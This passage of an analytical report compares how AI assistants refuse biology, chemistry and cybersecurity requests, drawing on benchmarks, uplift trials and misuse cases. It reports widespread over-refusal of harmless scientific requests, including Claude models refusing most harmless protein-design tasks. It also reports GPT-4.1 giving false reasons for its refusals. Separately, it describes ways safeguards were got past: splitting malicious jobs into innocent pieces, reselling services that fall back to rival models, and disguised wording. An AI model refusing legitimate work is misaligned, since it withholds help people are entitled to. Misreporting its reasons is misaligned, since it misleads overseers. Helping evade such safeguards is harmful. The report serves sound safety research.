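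If Anthropic was right about the other models, the new classifier can't have prevented much misuse, because an attacker could have used one of them instead. Programmers got more false alarms, but Anthropic could offer its product again. A rival company could reasonably conclude that a wide safety margin would hurt it less than a public bypass, and widen its own. On the customer side, Andrew Bloster of the software security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders had become wary of relying on AI services that can disappear from the market.

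After the relaunch, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifier is meant to distinguish. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses include much of the daily work of professional security testers, who break into clients' systems with permission. Fable blocks these too, until Anthropic has better ways of knowing who is asking. Low-risk dual uses mostly help defenders, and Anthropic expects to allow many of them, though Fable still blocks a large share of them as a safety margin. Benign uses, such as debugging and installing security updates, should go through, and any block is probably a mistake.

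The published rules also make Fable's limits depend on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic lets Fable look for flaws that other widely available models can find and tries to stop it from looking for flaws that only Fable could find. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. An attacker who tricked a model into finding it before then would have gained a powerful weapon, but would gain nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

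This rule should loosen as other models improve. But it could stay strict if several companies adopted it and judged what is available by what rival assistants will actually do. Each company would then withhold an ability because no one else offered it. One permissive competitor or open-weight release would be enough to end the deadlock.

Anthropic relaxed its biology restrictions on 7 August with the rewritten classifier, which cut fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Fable can now interpret lab results, explain symptoms, teach biology and give clinicians more help. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic plans to open these fields through trusted access. Two months of refinement removed most false alarms on everyday questions but left the limits on professional research about the same.

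### What became of the common industry bar

In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised to work with the government and its competitors towards "a common industry bar", meaning a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing. It wanted governments to eventually turn the rules into law and apply them equally to every leading developer.

Anthropic's first contribution was a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. It drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much ability the attacker gains, how many different tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. The total score places the jailbreak at one of five levels, each several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new gets the lowest level regardless of its other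 scores. In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious Amazon's finding was. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the finding would presumably have rated very low on this scale.

The scale grades failures but does not specify what to refuse. Companies that used it would still need to agree on which abilities are dangerous, and that agreement would probably make their refusals more similar. Anthropic published the scale as an early draft and asked for criticism.

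Most developments since then concern how companies test and release models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US government was negotiating voluntary release standards in July. By August it had a draft framework for vetting new models, but Fortune (2026) found that the White House planned to show the details only to a select group of companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI developers were unhappy about this. A secret standard can make the large companies more alike without users or outside researchers being able to tell why.

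OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then started work on a standards body of their own. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027 and says the body would have no government oversight.

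*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting by 李, lists the body's planned tasks: supporting outside testing before release, writing rules for reporting incidents, spelling out how companies should keep their existing promises, and accrediting auditors. The founders do not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worry that the body will become a barrier to smaller competitors, especially those that publish their models. Assistants and models outside the scheme can also keep answering requests that members refuse.

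At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls, outside audits and review by an independent committee of each company's board. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path to self-regulation that leaves other questions open.

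The signatories agreed on dates only in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company will form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Because the standards are internal, the six companies could meet the deadline with six different standards.

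Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would require models to meet government safety standards, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three is law. Nearly half a year after Anthropic's proposal, the companies have moved closer on audits and testing, but their published commitments don't specify which questions about biology or hacking an assistant should answer.

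### What pushes companies apart

A company that refuses too many requests gives customers a reason to leave. Anthropic faced this pressure after Fable's launch, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes its next model, Opus 5, as a partial answer to the complaints. Opus 5 reportedly hands cyber requests to a fallback less often than Fable does. It answers biology questions without a fallback because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

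Criticism can quickly change how a company restricts a topic. According to Fortune (2026), critics of Fable's hidden limits on AI research thought the limits broke a basic expectation that a tool either does the job or tells the user it won't. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic changed course two days after the launch, though Willison would have preferred the company to drop the limits altogether.

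This kind of competition mainly rewards companies for fixing refusals that many paying customers notice, such as those on code and everyday health questions. A few virologists bring in much less revenue, and helping them carries more risk. Companies may therefore compete hard on borderline questions within a restricted topic but leave the core restrictions unchanged. If they all loosen the same popular categories, their restrictions may even become more alike.

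Some developers publish open-weight models even though they lose control of the copies, and these releases weaken the case for other companies' restrictions. In the June dispute, Anthropic defended Fable partly by pointing out what Kimi K2.7 could already do. Keven Knight, head of the security company Talion, told ITPro that Chinese progress made it too risky for the United States to keep Anthropic's models off the market for long.

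People also disagree about the danger. In June, Anthropic considered a bypass minor, but the US government shut down the product over it. The heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly questioned new AI oversight that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sought, although both later signed the Joint Commitment. The EU code and the American laws do little to settle such disputes, because two companies can agree that helping someone kill 50 people would be a catastrophe and still disagree about whether answering a question on protein design makes one more likely.

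Companies also restrict different requests because their models differ in ability. A company with a weaker model can fairly say that its answers give an attacker little extra help, and so restrict less than the leader does. As its models catch up, they will reach the same thresholds in its own safety policy, and the company will have the same reasons to tighten its restrictions. Companies with identical policies may therefore refuse quite different requests at a given time.

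## How alike are the assistants' refusals in practice?

Researchers can measure how alike assistants' refusals are by sending each assistant the same questions and comparing which ones it refuses. Several teams did this in 2026, mostly in biology.

The largest comparison is BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues built at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 questions by hand. Of these, 249 belong to the narrow set that could contribute to a catastrophe, 149 to the wider set about risky but legitimate research, and 144 to the harmless set. Sixty of the harmless questions are deliberately close to dangerous topics, such as general questions about how viruses reproduce or how biosafety rules work. Between April and July 2026, the team asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times.

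A question blocked by a company's filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller models voted on whether the reply contained the substance requested. A useful answer counted as an answer even if it came with warnings, but a reply that gave general information in place of what was requested counted as a refusal.

Marshall and colleagues think assistants should refuse the 398 risky questions in the first two sets when an ordinary member of the public asks them. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model, refused 5.6 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent. Models from the same company also differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model than Sonnet, refused 41.1 per cent.

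The models were much more alike on the harmless questions, where most of them answered over 98 per cent. Claude models were the main exceptions, with Sonnet 4.6 answering 76.3 per cent and Opus 4.7 answering 78.7 per cent. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes these wrongful refusals to misjudgements about questions close to dangerous topics. That explanation fits most of them, but 10 of the 33 harmless questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually refused came from ordinary fields such as protein engineering and stem-cell biology.

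### How far the refusals overlap

Marshall and colleagues also looked at which questions each model refused, since two assistants that each refuse half of the risky questions might refuse the same half or opposite halves. They found that refusals were largely nested, meaning that a cautious model mostly refused whatever a less cautious one refused, and more. Where this holds, someone refused by one assistant gains nothing by trying a stricter one. The pattern has exceptions, notably xAI's Grok models, which refused a rather different set of questions from models with similar overall refusal rates.

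Only 10 of the 398 risky questions drew refusals from all 52 models, and nine of those came from the catastrophe set. A model counted as refusing a question if it refused in at least seven of ten attempts. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 questions. Adding five more models raised the total to 388, and the remaining 46 added nothing. One very permissive model thus removed nearly all joint refusal, much as the simple model of four assistants and a permissive fifth would predict.

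A comparison of the leading closed models is more informative for people who want the strongest assistants. On 2 July the team retested one from each of four companies. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95.0 per cent of the risky questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.5 per cent, Grok 4.20 68.0 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 52.3 per cent. If their refusals had been independent, all four would have refused about 25 per cent of the questions (0.950 × 0.735 × 0.680 × 0.523). If the other three had refused every question that GPT-5.5 refused, all four would have refused 52 per cent.

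At least one of the four assistants answered around 60 per cent of the requests, and all four refused the other 40 per cent or so. That is about 1.6 times the share expected if they refused independently. It is a little over halfway from independence to perfect nesting, or a *c* of about 0.55 in the earlier formula.

These figures are approximate. The individual rates are averages over ten attempts, whereas the joint figure depends on the seven-in-ten rule, and "around 60 per cent" is rounded. If the true joint figure were 38 per cent, *c* would be about 0.5; if it were 42 per cent, *c* would be about 0.6.

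As with the frightening words in the earlier example, the overlap doesn't prove that the companies share a rule, because competent judges will all tend to refuse the most obviously dangerous questions. The table below divides the questions into two hypothetical halves, with refusal rates chosen so that each model's average matches its real rate. Within each half, the models' refusals are independent of one another.

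| Risky questions | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 | GPT-5.5 | All four refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously dangerous half | 100% | 95% | 92% | 85% | 74% |
| Less obvious half | 90% | 52% | 44% | 19.6% | 4% |
| All questions | 95% | 73.5% | 68% | 52.3% | 39% |

The result is 39 per cent, almost exactly what Marshall and colleagues observed, although the invented models share only an ability to recognise danger. Some of the real overlap probably comes from the same ability, as the test's designers would hope.

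On this test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused at most a few per cent of the harmless questions, so a harmless user who tried all four assistants would nearly always have got an answer.

### Companies differ more than countries

Weidener and colleagues ran a narrower test in May 2026. Their *RefusalBench* contains 141 requests for help with designing proteins, arranged in 47 groups of three. Each group sets the same task for three different proteins: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a protein from the most tightly controlled organisms. If a model refuses only the third request, the protein must be the reason.

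The researchers sent each request to 19 models five times. The strict refusal rate, which doesn't count hedged or partial help, ranged from 0.1 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to 94.6 per cent for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

A developer's home country explained little of this spread. Kimi, a Chinese model, had the highest refusal rate, while DeepSeek V3.2, also Chinese, refused 0.6 per cent. On the harmless requests, the median refusal rate was 4.3 per cent for American models and 1.5 per cent for Asian ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the test included only six Asian models and one European model, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

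The company mattered far more. The four Claude models refused 93.1 per cent of the requests in the middle group, compared with 16.5 per cent for other companies' models. The judges attributed 99.8 per cent of Claude's refusals to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this uniformity points to a filter that issues a few standard refusals rather than a model weighing each case. Changing the Claude models' general instructions barely affected their refusals, which fits that explanation.

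Weidener and colleagues then grouped the models by which requests they refused, regardless of how many. One group contained the four Claude models, Kimi, Grok 4.20 and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini, and the other contained the remaining eleven models in the analysis. Grok refused 3.0 per cent of harmless requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 per cent, but both refused more as the protein became more dangerous. Two assistants can therefore rank requests by danger similarly but start refusing at very different levels of danger.

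BioTIER shows a similar pattern. Marshall and colleagues found that how often a model refused accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in refusals between models. The next most important difference, accounting for 10 per cent, was the kind of question refused. Claude models more often refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones, whereas recent models from OpenAI and Google mainly refused practical ones.

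One model in *RefusalBench*, DeepSeek R1, seemed to show a pattern of refusals that was the opposite of Claude's, with refusals concentrated in requests to write computer code. This finding looks shaky because, by the strict count, R1 refused only about 2 of roughly 700 attempts. The pattern probably comes mainly from replies that the judges marked as empty or off-topic, and those may have nothing to do with policy.

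### Why the two biology tests disagree

The two tests give fairly similar results for Grok and broadly similar results for Claude, but completely different impressions of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5. The table shows the percentage of each kind of question that each model refused, using the May result for models that Marshall and colleagues tested twice.

| Model | Risky, BioTIER | Harmless, BioTIER | Most sensitive, RefusalBench | Harmless, RefusalBench |
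|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 24 | 100 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96 | 21 | 100 | 77 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80 | 2 to 5 | 82 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67 | about 2 or less | 88 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | about 2 or less | 17 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | under 30 | about 2 or less | 95 | 92 |

For GPT-5.5, the most likely reason is that the questions differ. Most of BioTIER's harmless questions are short and conceptual, the kind a student might ask. All the harmless requests in RefusalBench are about computational protein work, and many ask for a detailed method. The type of task greatly affects how often models refuse, even when the protein is harmless. Claude models refused 10 per cent of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 84 per cent of harmless requests to design an enzyme.

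A third test, *BioSecBench-Refusal*, supports this reading. It gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, many with data files attached. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40 per cent of them, and the model itself declined another 4 per cent. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to be permissive with textbook biology and much stricter with laboratory work, a difference that a single refusal rate for biology would hide.

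Kimi's results are harder to explain, and Weidener and colleagues don't suggest a cause. They reached the models through Anthropic's own interface, Amazon's Bedrock service and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. A filter between the researchers and Kimi could have blocked requests that Kimi itself would have answered, but this is a guess.

Instructions from whoever sets up the assistant can also change how often it refuses. RefusalBench told every model that it was a helpful research assistant in computational biology. In a follow-up on 36 of the requests, Amazon's Nova Pro refused nothing under three other set-ups, but refused 86.7 per cent when the instructions included the words "When in doubt, refuse." Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more harmless requests when told that the user was a qualified researcher (62 per cent, up from 42 per cent).

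BioTIER and RefusalBench also score empty replies differently. When a model returned an empty reply in BioTIER, the graders looked at its written-out reasoning, if they could get it, and counted the question as answered if the substance appeared there. This could make a model that shows its reasoning look more permissive than it seems to its users. RefusalBench put empty replies in a separate category and left them out of the strict rate.

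### Chemistry and cybersecurity

For *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked eleven models how to make 282 substances. Fifty were harmless, and the rest were drugs banned in sport, poisons, explosives, legally controlled drugs and chemical weapons. When set to reason at length, Claude Fable 5 refused about 94 per cent of the restricted substances, GPT-5.5 about 85 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 64 per cent and Claude Opus 5 about 33 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost none. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused nearly everything, including about 95 per cent of the harmless substances when the request gave only a chemical structure.

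The models also differed in which substances they refused to help with. Most were strictest about chemical weapons and explosives and less strict about sports drugs. Among drugs controlled under American law, Gemini refused about 87 per cent of the most restricted class but 21 per cent of the least restricted class tested, while GPT-5.5 refused more than 90 per cent of every class tested. In a second set of 201 designer drugs, Fable refused every peptide (a short chain of the building blocks of proteins) and GPT-5.5 refused none. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned associations with particular kinds of molecule, not on a general idea of chemical danger.

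As the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 illustrates, refusal rates measured through a programming interface can overstate what ordinary users lose, because the fallback in Anthropic's app may still give them an answer.

Refusals are most alike in cybersecurity. Saebo and colleagues tested ten models on 430 tasks involving software flaws. Five of the seven closed models refused every request that the researchers classed as risky, but their refusal rates on safe requests ranged from 28 to 62 per cent.

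The published rates aren't enough to work out what share of safe requests all five models refused. That share can't be higher than 28 per cent, the lowest individual rate, and would be about 4 per cent at most if the models' refusals were independent. A security worker limited to these five models could therefore face anything from a minor nuisance to the loss of more than a quarter of legitimate help. But the three open-weight models in the test rarely refused anything, and they completed about 60 per cent of the risky tasks that the researchers could check automatically.

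Even specialists disagree about where to draw the line. Three security experts rated how far a demonstration of each flaw would take an attacker towards a working attack. Saebo and colleagues compared the ratings in pairs and found that the two experts agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky only 82 per cent of the time. Some disagreement between assistants is therefore to be expected.

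### Refusals change after release

Each of these results describes a model on a particular date. When Marshall and colleagues retested the four leading models in July, only Claude Opus 4.8 behaved as it had in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on risky questions had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. No model's refusal rate on the harmless questions changed by more than about 2 points.

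Gemini was the most permissive of the four assistants in May, but seven weeks later, in July, GPT-5.5 was. If the assistants refused independently of one another, the May rates would give a joint refusal rate of 23 per cent, close to the 25 per cent for July. By that measure, the group as a whole hardly became stricter or looser.

The change in Gemini came almost entirely from blocks outside the model. These blocks accounted for none of its refusals in May and nearly all of them in July. Google had apparently added or tightened a filter without changing the model's name.

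SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 per cent of the harmless questions on 29 October and 56.7 per cent on 5 November, or roughly 28 more of the 144. It still refused about 99 per cent of the risky ones. Anthropic had said it was continuing to reduce false alarms, and it seems to have done so here without letting more risky questions through. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5 per cent of the risky questions in early October but only about 80 per cent a month later. Most other models' results changed little.

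Even after its improvement, Opus 5.5 answered far fewer harmless questions than any of the 52 models in the original study, whose lowest score was 76.3 per cent. In July, SecureBio could fairly say that over-refusal was a problem in only a few models. That may still be true, but the problem is now much more severe in one of the leading assistants.

A new version of a model can bring an equally abrupt change. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were practically indistinguishable. Opus 4.7 refused everything Opus 4.6 had refused, plus 23 more of the 141 requests. Twenty-one of those 23 were harmless. Opus 4.6 already refused all the most sensitive requests, so Opus 4.7 could not score better on those.

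Companies rarely announce such changes, but regular testing can detect them in other subjects too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduced AI Watchman, a system that prompts models to repeat Wikipedia articles on 421 social and political topics. It tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek about every two weeks. Overall refusal rates were low, between 1.2 and 3.9 per cent. But GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose sharply in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing some material about medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues noticed that both shifts coincided with political events, though they could not show that the events caused them.

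The developer's home country made a clear difference in that study. DeepSeek often refused topics that are politically sensitive in China, while OpenAI's models did not. Chinese law requires AI companies to make their models' output follow official values, which may explain why home country matters more for refusals about politics than it seems to for refusals about proteins.

AI Watchman also showed that a model's stated reason for refusing can be unreliable. In its first run, GPT-4.1 attributed 103 of its 166 refusals to the length of the text, although it repeated longer articles. Comparing assistants' explanations is therefore a poor way to find out whether their policies match.

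### Similar topics, different lines, some shared mistakes

Assistants' policies are most alike in which topics they restrict. Every leading closed assistant in these tests refused a substantial share of risky requests in at least one of the three fields. Many open-weight models, and some closed ones, fit this pattern much less well. For example, three models from the French company Mistral refused only about 10 per cent of BioTIER's risky questions.

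The assistants mostly draw different lines within biology and chemistry. In July, GPT-5.5 answered nearly half of the risky biology questions, while Opus 4.8 answered one in twenty. The assistants come closer to a common line in cybersecurity, but only because five of the seven closed models refused every risky question. They differed by a factor of two on the safe questions.

Published results seldom show whether different companies' assistants wrongly refuse the same harmless requests, but they do show that the assistants make similar kinds of mistakes. *BioSecBench-Refusal* compared its routine tasks with 46 invented ones that hid a real danger in an attached file or behind innocent wording. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the dangerous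 ones, and nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often.

In one pair of tasks, the routine request named a snake toxin because the user wanted molecules that would bind to it, as an antivenom does. The dangerous request asked for help producing a protein without saying that it was toxic, though the data showed this. A filter that reacts to words will refuse the routine request and allow the dangerous one. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many dangerous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the same wording triggered both. This correlation doesn't show whether two companies' models refused the same individual tasks.

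Assistants can also be alike in what they don't refuse. Marshall and colleagues found one theme in the catastrophe set, left unnamed for safety, where 36 of the 52 models answered all 12 questions and even the strictest model answered half. Either the companies have all overlooked the same danger, or they consider these questions less dangerous than the experts do.

The evidence on wrongful refusals is more encouraging. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 3.8 per cent of the harmless protein requests in *RefusalBench* and Grok 4.20 refused 3.0 per cent, so no more than 3.0 per cent can have been refused by both. A protein scientist whom Claude turned away in May 2026 could usually have got some help from one of them, though it might not have been as good as the help Claude could have given.

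## How much misuse do the restrictions prevent?

A refusal prevents an attack only if someone wants to cause harm, the assistant's answer would bring them closer to it, the refusal keeps the answer from them, and they can't get equally good help elsewhere. The amount of misuse prevented is roughly the product of these four factors, so it is low if any one of them is low. Researchers have run good experiments on how much AI helps, but they know much less about how many people would try to cause harm.

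### Who would try?

Many people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals and suspected state hackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 to break into companies and government bodies. According to Anthropic, some of their campaigns would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

Biological attacks are so rare that estimates rest mostly on judgement. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considers the risk that a lone person or tiny group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He supposes that about 20 per cent of people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make such a virus, as could about 1 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. He guesses that only 0.3 in a million of the doctorate holders would want to each year, and a tenth of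 that proportion of the graduates. After allowing for arrests and failed releases, he estimates a 0.15 per cent chance of such an epidemic per year.

Righetti then imagines an AI system that lets another 10 per cent of the graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan the attack. The number of capable people rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1 per cent if nobody adds safeguards. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of capable people, though he also assumes that somewhat more of them would try. His 90 per cent ranges are wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the AI system and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with it. Eleven reviewers, six specialists and five forecasters with strong records, gave median estimates of 0.1 per cent without the system and 0.6 per cent with it.

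*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The survey measures expert opinion, so it doesn't show how many attackers there are.

### How much would an unrestricted assistant help?

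*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks they worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. A random half had only the internet. The other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The comparison therefore measures what an unrestricted assistant adds to the internet.

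Access to AI made no measurable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6 per cent). There were some signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent kept human cells growing, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.74 to 2.6.

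So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results still make a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least with the models available that summer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' trust in AI declined over the weeks. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave some novices ChatGPT o1 and others only the internet, but was too small to yield a statistically significant result.

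Some people concluded from the 2025 trial that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that no text can convey, so better models would change little. Others concluded that the models weren't good enough yet. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, used the participants' chats and notebooks to test these two explanations.

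Rodriguez and colleagues looked closely at a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list and the right method for joining them, which they could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials, Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 who went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. Twelve completed the task, so 31 had failed before the hands-on step and 17 failed during it. The difficulty had seemed to lie in the laboratory work because the original study recorded that 56 of the 60 had ordered the correct materials, but many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

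The success rate in the laboratory was therefore up to 41 per cent (12 of 29), not 21 per cent (12 of 56). If all 60 people had started with a good plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice in 2025, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. That makes the trial's result less reassuring, but it doesn't show that novices with 2026 models would succeed. In November 2026 they still treated a trial with newer models as future work.

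Novices gain far more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 people without a biology background difficult questions and programming problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had taken four of the same tests with the internet but no AI, and with 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novices with AI beat them on three of the four. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

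The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues tested the part of the work that language models are best at, and Hong and colleagues tested whether that strength carries over to hands-on laboratory work with living cells. An attacker needs both parts, as well as materials and a place to work, which Hong and colleagues supplied. But both studies used novices. Someone with laboratory training can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, so they might gain more from the same model.

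Newer models still have weaknesses that matter for research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked each to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments and did better after a one-sentence hint, so they seem to lack judgement more than knowledge. A novice, unlike a trained person, probably couldn't supply such a hint.

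The 2025 trial slightly reassured forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before the results came out. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the real figure, and the virologists surveyed were the furthest off. After learning the result, the group lowered its median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. It would raise the estimate to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. But it expected a success rate of only 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat. The forecasters did not have the reanalysis, which might have made them less confident.

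### How often does a refusal stop the help?

In mid-2025, refusals did little to stop a persistent person. Most participants with access to AI in Zhang and colleagues' study used ordinary leading models, and 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. These results predate the much stricter classifiers that companies introduced in 2026.

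In cybersecurity, refusals seem to have slowed people down without stopping them. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a trial in which people attempted hacking challenges with or without AI. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of these had to follow up three or more times. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, although neither difference was statistically significant. Delays from refusals will matter to an attacker who has a deadline or gives up easily, but may not matter to a patient one.

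Splitting a task into smaller requests gets around an assistant's restrictions better than repeating a refused request. Anthropic describes an attacker in Iran who built software for spying on people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less reliably when he divided the job into small pieces that each looked like ordinary web development. A test that sends a model one alarming question at a time will therefore overstate how well the model resists an attacker who plans ahead and divides the task.

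The recent classifiers do withhold real ability in biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score lower than their predecessors on its tests of risky biological skills because they refuse to answer. These scores measure what a person gets by asking plainly, and are less informative about what a person could get by disguising the question or taking it to another company. In SecureBio's July comparison of four leading assistants, at least one answered about 60 per cent of the risky questions, so a person refused by the strictest assistant can often get an answer from another.

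Refusals probably work best against the people who most need help. An expert can describe a dangerous project as a vaccine study and do without much of the advice. A novice is more likely to state the purpose outright and less likely to notice that a substitute answer is wrong. So safeguards may work better against novices, who account for most of the added danger in Righetti's calculation, than the average bypass rate suggests.

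### What the known cases show

Anthropic's report includes five biology cases, with outcomes ranging from a complete block to no block. Anthropic thinks all five could have supported weapons development, but it notes that the people involved are working scientists and does not claim that any of them meant harm.

In the first case, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The application described the research as civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The requests came through a service that gave researchers in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude. Its developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The research continued, and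 Claude helped edit some of its results.

The second case is the best evidence that restrictions reduce help. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Over thousands of messages, these models helped with study design, data analysis and writing. Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards here, but its judgement fits what is known about those models.

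The restrictions did not stop the other three. A customer of another reselling service used Opus 5, which has no biology fallback, to draft a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins with little interference, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to block new research on molecules that might become painkillers. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

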